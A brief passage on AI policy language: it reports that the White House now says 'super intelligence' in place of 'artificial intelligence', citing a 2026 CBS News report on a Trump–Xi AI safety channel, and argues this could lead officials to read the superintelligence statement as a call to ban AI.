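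The White House has begun to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and it says Xi agreed to the change, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This makes the word "superintelligence" harder to use, because an American official could now read the superintelligence statement as a call to prohibit AI altogether.
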